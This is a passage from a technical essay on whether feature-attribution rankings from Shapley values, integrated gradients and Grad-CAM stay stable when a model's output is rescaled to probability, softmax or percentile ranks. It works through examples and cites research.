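where the sum runs over all companies. The first brackets add up to 1, so the difference is an average. Pick the size of the company at random from 0 to d − 2, pick a company of that size at random, and compare the output with i added to the output with j added.

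With only two features, a and b, there are no others to combine them with, so their ranking depends only on whether the model's output is higher with a alone or with b alone. Any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs therefore preserves the ranking. This depends on the attribution rule treating both features alike. Doignon and colleagues construct a rule that gives a's contribution a weight of 0.9 when a enters first and 0.1 when it enters second, while b's weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If b alone is worth 0 and a alone is worth 1, a ranks first when the two together are worth 2 but second when they are worth 3, although the order of the outputs is the same in both cases.

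With more features, the simplest condition that guarantees the order is that i gives at least as high an output as j when added to any set of the other features. Every term in the sum is then zero or positive, and an increasing transformation keeps it that way. If i gives a strictly higher output with at least one of those sets, its attribution stays strictly higher under any strictly increasing transformation. A transformation that creates ties could make the two attributions equal, but it couldn't make j's higher.

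Game theorists call this relation desirability. *Desirability and social rankings* (Aleandri, Fritz and Moretti, 2024) gives the example of a parliament with two houses, where a bill needs four votes in each. Three parties have two seats each in the lower house and 2, 1 and 2 seats in the upper house. Parties 1 and 3 together can pass a bill in both houses, but parties 2 and 3 can pass it only in the lower one. No party can pass a bill in either house alone. Party 1 is therefore at least as useful as party 2, both alone and with party 3, and its Shapley value is higher for any numbers assigned to "fails", "passes one house" and "passes both", provided they increase in that order.

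Additive models meet the condition if there is a single baseline. Suppose feature i adds 2 to the log-odds and feature j adds 1, regardless of the other features. Adding i to any set of the other features then gives log-odds one unit higher than adding j to the same set, and so a higher probability and at least as high a percentile rank. This is why the features of a logistic regression keep their signed order when the attributions explain probability instead of log-odds.

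The order of features is also the same on all scales if some strictly increasing transformation of the output makes the coalition values additive. Adding the feature with the larger contribution then gives a higher output than adding the other, whichever other features are present. *Beyond Additivity* (2025) proposes estimating the transformation and the features' contributions together. One of its examples covers non-negative outputs whose squares, or other fixed powers, are additive. A price that is the product of a separate factor for each feature is another case, since its logarithm is a sum.

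The requirement that one feature beat another in every coalition is similar to complete dominance, a criterion statisticians use to compare predictors in a regression. One predictor completely dominates another if adding it improves the fit more in every submodel that contains neither. *Exploring predictors' importance in binomial logistic regressions* (Soares, 2025) applies this criterion to a model of where a bird species lives on a small tropical island. The coalition values there measure the fit of refitted submodels rather than predictions, but the comparison works the same way.

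Six predictors form 15 pairs, and each pair requires a comparison in 16 submodels. Only three pairs have a predictor that improves the fit more than the other in all 16: remoteness dominates land use and slope, and distance to the coast dominates slope. These pairs keep their order under any of the software's four measures of fit, because all four rise with the likelihood on a given dataset. The order of the other pairs is not guaranteed, even where the averages are far apart. Remoteness improves the fit by 0.122 on average and altitude by only 0.042, but altitude adds more in the four submodels that already contain both rainfall and distance to the coast. Those submodels are among the best-fitting ones, so a measure that stretched differences at the top of the range far enough would rank altitude above remoteness.

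### The threshold test

The order of two features is stable if one gives a higher output than the other alongside every set of other features, but this condition is not necessary. In an example from Doignon and colleagues, a alone has an output of 5 and b alone has 2, while a with c has 3 and b with c has 4. Feature b gives the higher output alongside c, but the order is still stable. The lower of a's two outputs is higher than the lower of b's (3 against 2), and the same is true of their higher outputs (5 against 4). An increasing transformation preserves both comparisons, so a always has the larger average.

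In the reversal example, the sorted outputs cross. In the comparison of a and b on the first scale, a's outputs are 1 and 6 and b's are 2 and 4, so a has both the lowest and the highest output. The outputs also cross for a and c (1 and 8 against 3 and 4) and for b and c (2 and 8 against 3 and 6).

Sorting works this simply with three features because each company has the same weight. With more features, the Shapley weights vary with the size of the company, and adding up weights is easier than sorting. At a threshold t, the threshold attribution of i minus that of j equals the total weight of the companies in which the output with i is above t, minus the same total for j.

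The main theorem of Doignon and colleagues uses this comparison, and it holds for a broad class of rules. One player ranks at least as high as another in every ordinally equivalent game exactly when it does so in every threshold game. Here are the threshold attributions for the reversal example, with thresholds measured on the first scale:

| Range of thresholds | Feature a | Feature b | Feature c | Weight, first scale | Weight, second scale |
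|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 to 8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 to 9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

One direction of the theorem holds because the Shapley values on any scale are weighted sums of the threshold attributions. An increasing transformation gives no threshold a negative weight, so if one feature's attribution is at least as large as another's at every threshold, its Shapley value is also at least as large.

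Conversely, the guarantee fails if the order fails at even one threshold. Feature b leads a by 0.5 for thresholds between 1 and 2, but a leads overall by 0.5 on the first scale. Stretching the step from 1 to 2 until it is 3 units long, while keeping the other steps the same, adds 1 to b's lead on that step, so b then leads overall by 0.5. The general proof works the same way, by stretching the step at a threshold where the order fails until it outweighs all the others.

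In this example, a ranks above b exactly when the step from 4 to 6 is longer than the step from 1 to 2, and b ranks above c exactly when the step from 6 to 8 is longer than the step from 2 to 3. An analyst can choose the lengths of these four steps independently, so any of the six possible rankings can result from a strictly increasing transformation.

Games with only two distinct values always pass the test. Any ordinally equivalent game also has two values in the same order, so it can be obtained from the original by multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant. A lender can therefore code "approve" and "decline" as 0 and 1 or as −10 and 500 without changing the order of the features.

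This guarantee no longer holds once the model can output a third value. The credit example with two interchangeable warning signs and an aggravating feature had only three distinct outputs, and the order of its features reversed.

The theorem also covers the sign of an attribution. A feature that the model ignores has an attribution of zero at every threshold, so comparing feature i with such a feature shows whether i's attribution can change sign. If i's threshold attributions are never negative, its attribution can't become negative on any increasing scale.

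### Rankings that use only the order

Another way to get a stable ranking is to replace the Shapley value with a rule that uses only the order of the coalitions. Aleandri and colleagues analyse several such rules. The lexicographic excellence rule, or lex-cel, ranks players by how often they appear among the best coalitions and breaks ties by moving down to the next best. CP-majority compares two players by adding each to the same group of other players, and counts one vote per group for whichever player gives the better coalition.

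Each rule must give the same ranking for both columns of the reversal example, but the two rules give different results. Lex-cel ranks a first, then b, then c, because a and b form the best coalition after the full one, and a and c form the next. CP-majority ties all three pairs at one vote each. A dual version of lex-cel starts from the worst coalitions and penalises the players that appear there, which gives c, b, a. The analyst no longer has to choose an output scale, but must instead decide whether the best or the worst coalitions matter most. These rules produce only a ranking, with no amounts that add up to the output.

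### Averaging over background data

When coalition values are averaged over background data, changing the output scale can change their order, as it did in the SHAP package's squashing example. The new game may therefore not be ordinally equivalent to the old one, so the theorem doesn't apply directly.

The threshold test still works if it uses threshold attributions averaged over the background rows. By linearity, a feature's attribution for each row is a weighted sum of its threshold attributions, and the weights are the same for all rows because they depend only on the output level. The feature's average attribution is therefore the same weighted sum of its averaged threshold attributions. If feature i's averaged threshold attribution is at least as large as j's at every threshold, no increasing transformation can put j ahead. If it is smaller at any threshold, stretching the output enough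 at that step puts j ahead, as before.

The guarantee for two features no longer holds over many rows. The difference between their threshold attributions is the share of rows above the threshold when only i takes its explained value, minus the share when only j does. For a single row, each share is either 0 or 1, so the feature that gives the higher output on its own never has the lower attribution at any threshold. Over many rows, which feature gives the larger share can depend on the threshold. In the squashing example, the share is lower with A for thresholds between 0 and 1, but lower with B for thresholds between 1 and 100.

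The order changes because different features can rank first against different background rows. If feature i contributes more than feature j when added to any set of other features, against every row, it also has the larger average attribution, because Merrick and Taly proved that the overall attribution is the average of the attributions against each row. With multiple rows, an additive model doesn't automatically meet this condition, since a feature's contribution depends on how far the explained value is from the value in each row. So in some cases in Kumar and Chandran's logistic regression, two features with positive attributions swapped places between log-odds and probability.

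### Keeping the absolute order

Charts that rank features by the absolute size of their attributions need a stronger condition. If φᵢ − φⱼ and φᵢ + φⱼ are both at least zero, then φᵢ is at least as large as both φⱼ and −φⱼ, so |φᵢ| ≥ |φⱼ|.

The same weights as before give the sum and difference of two features' attributions from the sum and difference of their threshold attributions. Suppose feature i's threshold attribution plus feature j's, and i's minus j's, are both nonnegative at every threshold. Then i's attribution is at least as large as j's in absolute value on every increasing scale. If feature i lowers the output, the same result holds when the sum and difference are never positive. With background data, the same test applies to the averaged attributions.

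Additive models with a single baseline always pass the first half of this test for the feature with the higher signed contribution, but they can fail the second half. In the logistic regression with log-odds effects of 2.1, −2 and −2, the threshold attributions of the first two features sum to −1/3 for thresholds between −1.9 and 0, so the first feature could stop ranking first by absolute value.

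Applying a threshold to a sum of contributions cannot reverse the order of two features if all the contributions have the same sign. Suppose a scorecard adds up points, and every feature of the explained case scores at least as many points as it does in the baseline. Cutting the total at a threshold then creates a weighted voting game, in which players have different numbers of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* (Zick, Skopalik and Elkind) notes that a player with more votes never has a smaller Shapley value than a player with fewer, whatever the quota. Shapley values in such a game are also never negative, so neither the signed nor the absolute order of the features can reverse.

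The sizes can still vary widely. In one of their examples, the players have 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 votes. When the quota is 8, the player with 8 votes has a Shapley value of one fifth, because it decides the outcome if it enters before all four larger players. When the quota is 16, its value is zero, because the four smallest players have only 15 votes between them and any larger player wins alone.

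### What an exact test costs

An exact test needs the model's output for every coalition. Ten features give 1,024 coalitions and thirty give more than a billion, and the work also grows in proportion to the number of background rows. Doignon and colleagues point out that testing one pair needs only the coalitions that contain exactly one of the two features, but that is still half of all coalitions. In *Lexicographic Social Ranking on Monotonic Coalitional Rankings*, Fritz and Moretti (2026) looked for shortcuts for lex-cel and a related rule in games where adding players never lowers a coalition's rank. Their methods only marginally improved the exponential worst case.

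For some models, algorithms can calculate ordinary attributions without going through the full list. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) prove that exact Shapley values for a sum of decision trees can be computed in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds for a single baseline and for background data. But if the trees vote on a yes-or-no answer, the problem is NP-hard even with a single baseline, so no polynomial-time method exists unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

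Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of trees. Each tree votes yes if one of the puzzle's conditions holds and an extra feature is switched on. The proof then adds just enough trees that always vote no for the majority to be yes only when all the conditions hold. The extra feature has a positive attribution exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether such a puzzle has one is a standard hard problem. Applying a threshold to a boosted credit model's log-odds also gives a yes-or-no answer from a sum of trees. The lender's software may therefore calculate the log-odds attributions quickly but have no fast exact way to check whether their order would stay the same on other scales.

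The choice of scale can also make attributions harder to calculate. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) shows that, when features are independent, exact SHAP attributions are easy to calculate for linear regression but #P-hard for logistic regression. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions can be checked quickly. The two models differ only in the curve that logistic regression uses to convert the weighted sum of the features to a probability.

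Scorecards with whole-number points are an exception. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (Kakimura and Terai, 2025) shows how to calculate the Shapley values of all n players in a weighted voting game in time proportional to n·q·log q, where q is the quota. This is fast unless the points are enormous. For other large models, analysts have to estimate the threshold attributions from a random sample of companies. A large enough sample can reveal a clear failure at some threshold, but passing a sampled test doesn't prove that the order is stable, because a rare company missing from the sample could still reverse it.

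## Gradients and integrated gradients under rescaling

An exact stability test for Shapley values may need the output of every coalition. For the gradient at a single input, the chain rule is enough. If f is the original output and g is the transformation, then

∂g(f)/∂xᵢ = g′(f(x)) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

The factor g′(f(x)) is the slope of g at the explained case's output, so it is the same for every feature. If the slope is positive, rescaling preserves the gradients' signs, their ratios, and their order by signed or absolute value, no matter how the features interact.

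The slope of the conversion from log-odds to probability is p(1 − p). The credit applicant with full utilisation and the worst payment record has a probability of 0.731, so the slope is 0.197. The gradients fall from 2 and 3 to 0.393 and 0.590, still in a ratio of two to three. The conversion also preserves the ratio between attributions when each gradient is multiplied by the feature's distance from its baseline, because the distances don't depend on the output scale.

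A yes-or-no decision is flat on both sides of the cutoff, so its gradients there are all zero and the features have no order to preserve. Rounding can also make a probability's gradients zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, log-odds above about 17 give a probability of exactly 1, so software that calculates the slope as p(1 − p) returns zero for every feature.

### Averages of gradients

The guarantee applies to one input at a time. Averaging over several inputs combines gradients with different multipliers, because each multiplier is the slope of the rescaling function at that input's output.

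Suppose one applicant has log-odds of 4 and gradients of 3 and 0 for two features, and another has log-odds of 0 and gradients of 0 and 1. The average gradients are 1.5 and 0.5. Converting the output to probability multiplies each applicant's gradients by the slope of the sigmoid, which is 0.018 for the first applicant and 0.25 for the second, so the averages become 0.026 and 0.125. This reverses the order of the features' average gradients, although their order for each applicant stays the same.

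SmoothGrad reduces noise in image attributions by averaging gradients over many copies of one input, each with random noise added. Rescaling the output multiplies each copy's gradient by the slope of the rescaling function at that copy's output. Because the copies have different outputs, this can change their relative weights in the average. If the noise barely changes the output, the slopes are nearly equal and only features with similar attributions can switch order.

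### The weight along the path

Integrated gradients average over the points on a straight line from the baseline to the explained input. After rescaling, the formula becomes

IGᵢ[g(f)] = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ g′(f(α)) × ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

where f(α) is the output at point α of the path and the gradient is taken at the same point. The new factor g′(f(α)) is a weight. Converting log-odds to probability gives most weight to the parts of the path near even odds and little to the parts where the model is almost certain.

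Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, write path attributions in a form that makes the effect of rescaling easier to see. They cut the path into small steps and divide the change in output at each step among the features. With integrated gradients, a feature's share of a step is its gradient times its distance from the baseline, divided by the sum of these products over all features. Rescaling multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same slope, so it changes the amount divided at each step but not the features' shares.

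This gives a stability test that needs no coalitions. If the output keeps rising along the path, a feature's threshold attribution at c is its share at the point where the output reaches c. One feature's attribution is therefore at least as large as another's on every increasing scale exactly when its share is at least as large all along the path. If the output sometimes falls, it can cross the same threshold several times, and the shares at downward crossings count negatively.

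The credit example passes this test. Missed payments account for two thirds of the change at the start of the path and three fifths at the end, so they receive a larger attribution than utilisation on any increasing scale. On the probability scale, integrated gradients give 0.261 to utilisation and 0.422 to missed payments. These differ slightly from the Shapley values, although the two methods agree on the log-odds scale.

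### A curve applied to a weighted sum

Integrated gradients keep their order on every strictly increasing scale for a large class of models, those whose output is h(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d), where h is any smooth increasing curve. The gradient for feature i is wᵢ times the slope of h, which is the same for all features at each point on the path. Each attribution is therefore the feature's effect on the weighted sum, wᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′), times the average slope of h along the path. Changing the scale changes h and therefore the average slope, but not the ratios between attributions.

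Logistic regression belongs to this class. In the earlier example, three features changed the log-odds by 2.1, −2 and −2. The log-odds go from 0 to −1.9 and the probability from 0.500 to 0.130, so the average slope is 0.370/1.9, or 0.195. Multiplying each change by this slope gives probability attributions of 0.409, −0.389 and −0.389. In absolute value, feature 1 still has the largest attribution, whereas it had the smallest Shapley value for the same change in probability.

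The results differ because the methods evaluate the model at different points. Shapley values use feature combinations whose probabilities range from 0.018 to 0.891. Integrated gradients uses a straight path, along which all three features change together and the probability only moves between 0.500 and 0.130.

This property is proportionality, extended to models with weights and a nonzero baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that only integrated gradients satisfy it together with four other conditions: linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, and no negative attributions when moving features from the baseline towards the explained input never lowers the output. Shapley values satisfy these four, so they must violate proportionality.

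The guarantee assumes a single baseline. Expected gradients, a variant that averages over baselines drawn from the data, has a common factor that differs between baselines, so averaging can reverse the order, as it did with Shapley values in SHAP's squashing example.

### A reversal with two features

Once the features have curved effects of their own, two of them are enough for a reversal. Define the log-odds as

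f = 3 · clip(2x, 0, 1) + 3.5 · clip(2y − 1, 0, 1)

where clip(a, 0, 1) is a limited to the range from 0 to 1. The baseline is (0, 0) and the explained input is (1, 1). Both features increase at the same rate along the path, but x has its whole effect in the first half and y in the second:

| Part of the path | Feature with an effect | Rise in log-odds | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | x | 3 | 0.453 |
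| Second half | y | 3.5 | 0.046 |

The last two columns are also the attributions on the two scales. In log-odds, y gets slightly more than x, but in probability x gets almost ten times as much as y. By the time y has any effect, the probability is already 0.953 and has little room to rise.

Shapley values keep their signed order here, as they always do with two features and a single baseline. On the probability scale, they are 0.240 for x and 0.258 for y. They depend only on the model's outputs for the four combinations of baseline and explained values.

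Integrated gradients also depend on the model's outputs at inputs between those four combinations. If y had its effect in the first half of the path and x in the second, the four outputs would be the same, but the probability attributions would become 0.028 for x and 0.471 for y. The log-odds attributions would remain 3 for x and 3.5 for y.

The choice of path therefore matters more on some scales than on others. If the log-odds are a sum of separate feature effects, every path from the baseline to the input gives the same log-odds attributions, but the probability attributions depend on which features change early. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the straight line with a path that introduces an image's dominant structures before its fine details. In a model with additive log-odds, this change would alter the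 probability attributions but not the log-odds attributions.

### Flat stretches of the path

Image classifiers often reach most of their final output early on the path. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. They computed attributions for the logit, the raw score a network computes for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. They split each path where the logit had made 90% of its total rise.

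In Inception-v3, that point came on average 28% of the way along the path. The rest of the path accounted for a tenth of the rise in the logit, but its attributions were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the first part. The ratios for two other networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, were 1.8 and 1.7. Attributions can be large where the output hardly changes because positive and negative contributions from different pixels cancel in the total.

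To compare attributions from the two parts of the path, Miglani and colleagues removed pixels in order of attribution, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the gap between the two output curves. A larger gap means the ranking better reflects what the network uses. In Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 for the early part of the path, 0.157 for the plateau and 0.249 for the whole path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that gradients are more informative where the logit changes quickly, and illustrates this with attribution maps from the two regions.

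Converting the logit to a probability changes how heavily gradients on the plateau are weighted. If the probability on the plateau is 0.99, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, so the conversion suppresses most of the plateau's noise. If the logit levels off at a probability near 0.5, the plateau gets the greatest possible weight. Miglani and colleagues therefore conclude that the conversion can either mute or amplify gradients on the plateau, and they recommend plotting the output and the size of the gradient along the path.

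"Saturation" also refers to the flattening of the probability curve itself, and this usage can lead to the opposite advice. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) computes integrated gradients for the logit to avoid the small gradients this flattening causes. However, those small gradients also reduce the weight of a noisy plateau. Whether they help depends on whether the network's raw score is still changing meaningfully when the probability is close to 1.

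### Several classes

So far, each output has been an increasing transformation of the other. Logit and probability are related this way in a classifier with a single logit, which is then the log-odds. With several classes, the usual conversion is softmax, which gives class t the probability

pₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. The probability depends on all the logits. If three classes have logits of 5, 0 and 0, the first has a probability of 0.987. If the logits are 6, 8 and 0, the first class's logit is higher but its probability is only 0.119. No increasing function of a class's own logit can produce both results.

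The gradients differ by more than a common factor too:

∂pₜ/∂xᵢ = pₜ × ( ∂zₜ/∂xᵢ − Σₖ pₖ × ∂zₖ/∂xᵢ )

The sum subtracts each feature's probability-weighted average effect on the logits, which differs between features. Suppose one feature raises every logit at a rate of 2, and another raises only the target's logit, at a rate of 1. The first has the larger gradient for the target's logit, but its gradient for the target's probability is zero, while the second's is positive. The features' order can therefore change at a single input, without any averaging.

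Lerma and Lucas (2023) argue in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* for explaining probabilities rather than logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount depends on the input, so two networks could give identical predictions but have very different logit gradients. Lerma and Lucas add that the usual training loss for a correctly labelled example is −log pₜ, where pₜ is the target's probability. The gradient of pₜ is enough to calculate the gradient of this loss, whereas calculating it from logits requires the gradient of every logit.

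In a second paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2024) showed that someone could exploit the problem deliberately. They altered VGG19, a network trained on ImageNet, and tested it with Grad-CAM. This method produces a heatmap by weighting a layer's feature maps by their average gradients, adding them up and dropping the negative values. The alteration summed the activity in the top left corner of the network's last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit.

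The probabilities and their heatmaps didn't change, but the logit heatmaps now highlighted the top left corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Further training wouldn't remove the added term, because the term doesn't affect the loss. The experiment shows that logit heatmaps can depend on something irrelevant to the prediction, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a large shared term.

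Explaining the difference between two logits would also remove a shared term. So would explaining a class's log-odds, which with several classes are

log(pₜ/(1 − pₜ)) = zₜ − log Σₖ≠ₜ exp(zₖ)

The log-odds are a strictly increasing function of the class's probability, but the logit is not. An analyst who wants to attribute evidence rather than probability can therefore use the log-odds without depending on the shared term.

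### What happens to the heatmaps

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, derives an exact relation between the two kinds of Grad-CAM heatmap. Let Eₖ be the logit heatmap for class k before the method drops negative values. The probability heatmap for class t is then

pₜ × Σₖ≠ₜ pₖ × (Eₜ − Eₖ)

The probability heatmap is a weighted sum of the differences between the target's logit heatmap and those of the other classes, with the most weight on the most likely rivals. A region drops out if it supports the target and a likely rival equally. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph contains a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog, but the probability heatmap does not.

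The formula also explains a weakness of probability heatmaps. As the target's probability approaches 1, the other probabilities approach zero, and so does the whole heatmap. For one picture of an axolotl, the network ResNet-18 gave the target a probability within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. The probability heatmap failed to highlight the animal, while the logit heatmap highlighted it correctly.

Cai addresses this by explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, which adds Eₜ back to the heatmap. This prevents the heatmap from vanishing but brings back the shared term that Lerma and Lucas exploited. Explaining the class's log-odds would avoid both problems. Their heatmap is the probability heatmap divided by pₜ(1 − pₜ), which keeps the same pattern but replaces the vanishing weights with weights that add up to 1.

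Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, and suggest that logits may suit methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found the opposite for both kinds of method. They trained networks to give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contained a trigger pattern, so they knew which pixels caused that answer. They then swapped the pixels with the highest attributions for the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the attribution is good, this swap should remove the trigger and restore the original prediction.

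Across three image collections, path methods did better with logits, while Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities. For plain gradient methods, neither output was consistently better when judged by how often the wrong answer remained, but logits were better for locating the trigger. The choice of output made less difference in collections with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes, but the collections also contain different images, which may also contribute.

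The result for path methods conflicts with a more recent one. Kim and colleagues explained probabilities, following the original formulation of integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues defined for an output between 0 and 1. They scored methods by comparing the effects of inserting and deleting pixels in order of attribution. When they switched to logits, their own method's score fell in all nine combinations of three image collections and three networks. The average drop was 0.129, from about 0.405. The ranking of the methods they compared didn't change.

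Insertion and deletion tests usually track the network's probability, which may favour attributions for probability. Yang and colleagues checked for a similar bias by measuring recovery in both logits and probabilities, and the choice of measure didn't change which output worked better for each group of methods. But finding a planted trigger and predicting the effect of deleting pixels are different tasks. Together, the two experiments give no general reason to prefer either output for path methods.

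### Three scores for the same token

Language models also require a choice of which output to attribute, because they assign a logit, a log-probability and a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that an attribution needs a stated question, and compares integrated gradients for all three outputs. The model, OLMoE-1B-7B, answered 120 factual questions with up to 16 tokens each. The baseline replaced each token's numerical representation with zeros.

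For each pair of scores, Nguyen compared the two rankings of the prompt's tokens. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no overall relation. The top-five overlap is the average share of the five highest-ranked tokens that appear in both top-five lists.

| Scores compared | Spearman correlation | Top-five overlap | Increasing rescaling? |
|---|---|---|---|
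| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 | no |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 | no |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 | yes |

Only the last pair is a pure change of output scale. The other two pairs also change what is measured, because the logit depends only on the chosen token, while the other scores also depend on the competing tokens. Yet the last pair has the lowest agreement of the three.

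Nguyen's explanation is that the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability times the probability itself. That factor can't change the ranking at a single input, and can do so here only because the probability varies along the path. Suppose a token's probability rises from 1 in 100,000 at the baseline to nearly 1 at the real prompt. The rise to 1 in 100 accounts for 60% of the increase in log-probability but only 1% of the increase in probability. If different words matter early and late on the path, the two rankings can differ greatly even with exact arithmetic.

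Lerma and Lucas saw a small version of this contrast in heatmaps. Switching between probability and log-probability made barely any visible difference to Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a single input, but it did affect RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients along a path.

Numerical error could also have caused some of the disagreement in Nguyen's experiment. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. As the input moves along the path, the selected experts can change suddenly, making the output jump. A sum of gradients doesn't include that jump, so the attributions no longer add up to the total change in the output.

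Nguyen measured this failure of completeness for the logit on 60 of the questions. The median gap between the attributions' total and the actual change in output was 56% of that change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. Keeping the choice of experts fixed reduced the gap to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. The same code was accurate to within one part in 100,000 on a simple linear model, so a bug is unlikely to be the cause.

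Errors of this size could lower the correlation between the attributions for log-probability and probability, because the two scores weight the same path differently. The probability may rise mostly within a short stretch of the path, so its attributions may depend on very few of the sampled points. For example, if the log-odds climb evenly from −100 to 100, nearly all the rise in probability falls within 5% of the path, and only about one point of a 20-step calculation falls there.

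But errors shared by both attributions could make the rankings more alike. At each sampled point, the log-probability and probability gradients differ, apart from rounding, only by a factor that is the same for every feature, so the same irregularities in the model affect both attributions. The completeness figures are for the logit, so they can't be used to work out how much of the gap between 0.47 and 1 comes from error.

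The rankings contain some information, since for local next-token prediction they outperformed random rankings on 91% of targets in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the completeness gap was only weakly related to how well a ranking did. Even a ranking that beats a random one can change considerably with the number of steps.

Two more runs would help separate the causes. Repeating the attribution for one score with a different number of steps would show how much the rankings change when the scale stays the same. Fixing the choice of experts removes most of the jumps, so comparing log-probability with probability under that condition would show how much they still disagree.

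## Turning scores into ranks or percentiles

A percentile rank is an increasing transformation of a model's score, like a probability, but the shape of its curve comes from a population instead of a formula. If the reference population has n members with scores s₁ to sₙ, a case with score s has the percentile rank

F(s) = (number of members who score below s) / n

Apart from its treatment of ties, F is the population's cumulative distribution function. Its graph rises by 1/n just past each member's score and is flat elsewhere. The conversion therefore stretches crowded ranges of the score and compresses empty ones. If a tenth of applicants score between 600 and 605, those five points become ten percentile points, while a fifty-point gap with no applicants in it becomes zero percentile points.

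Converting everyone's log-odds to probabilities keeps their scores in the same order, so percentile ranks and their attributions are the same on either scale. However, an analyst who explains percentile ranks has to choose the population used to calculate them.

F is also an average of n yes-or-no outputs, each of which is 1 if the case scores above one particular member and 0 if it doesn't. By linearity,

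φᵢ[ F(f) ] = (1/n) × Σⱼ φᵢ[ 1(f > sⱼ) ]

A feature's percentile attribution is thus the average of its threshold attributions at the scores of the population's members.

### Ten applicants

Suppose ten applicants, numbered k = 0 to 9, have two features. Feature B is k/10, and feature A is 1 for applicant 9 and 0 for everyone else. The score is 10A + B, so applicants 0 to 8 score between 0 and 0.8, and applicant 9 scores 10.9. The ten applicants serve as both the background data and the reference population, and the attributions are for applicant 0.

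| Features at applicant 0's values | Average score | Average percentile rank |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 1 | 0.09 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

For the score, the attributions to A and B are −1 and −0.45, so A's is more than twice the size of B's. For the percentile rank, they are −0.045 and −0.405, so A's is one ninth the size of B's.

Setting A to 0 changes only the background row of applicant 9, whose score drops from 10.9 to 0.9. The row still ranks above the same nine applicants, so its percentile rank stays at 0.9. A affects the percentile rank only after B has been set to 0. Setting A to 0 then moves the row from above nine applicants to the bottom.

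The threshold attributions show exactly where the two scales part:

| Range of thresholds | A | B | Length in score | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.45 on average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 to 10 | −0.1 | 0 | 9.1 | 0 |
| 10 to 10.9 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.9 | 0 |

Applicant 9 makes up the remaining tenth of the population, and no combination of feature values scores above 10.9, so that threshold adds nothing. The bottom range contributes −0.045 for A and −0.405 for B on both scales. These are the full attributions for the percentile rank, but for the score, A gets another −0.91 from the range between 0.9 and 10, where nobody scores.

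### The same model with a different population

The population affects these attributions by supplying the replacement values, as background data always do, and by setting the ranks. Changing only the ranks can reverse the order of the features.

Suppose forty new applicants with A = 0.5 and scores between 5 and 5.9 join the reference population, while the original ten remain the background data. The model hasn't changed, applicant 0 still has a percentile rank of 0, and the score attributions for A and B are still −1 and −0.45. But the percentile attributions are now −0.089 for A and −0.081 for B, so A's is now the larger in magnitude. This happens because all forty newcomers score in the range that used to be empty, where only A makes a difference. A lender that updates its reference population every month could therefore report a different main reason for the same applicant's rank without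 retraining the model.

Real systems also leave open which population to rank against. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software vulnerability within 30 days. GitHub (2024) shows each estimate next to its percentile, for example a 90.534% probability at the 95th percentile. *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, a guide to these scores, notes that the percentiles cover every published vulnerability, while any one organisation has to deal with only some of them. Ranking only those would change the percentiles but not the probabilities.

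COMPAS, a risk assessment for people in the US criminal justice system, compares each person with a "norm group". According to its *FAQ Document*, each agency chooses the group, and the options include prison inmates, jail populations, people under community supervision and a composite of all three. Wisconsin's corrections department had been using a composite group when it drafted *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, which compares that group with samples of 17,593 and 3,546 of the state's own assessments.

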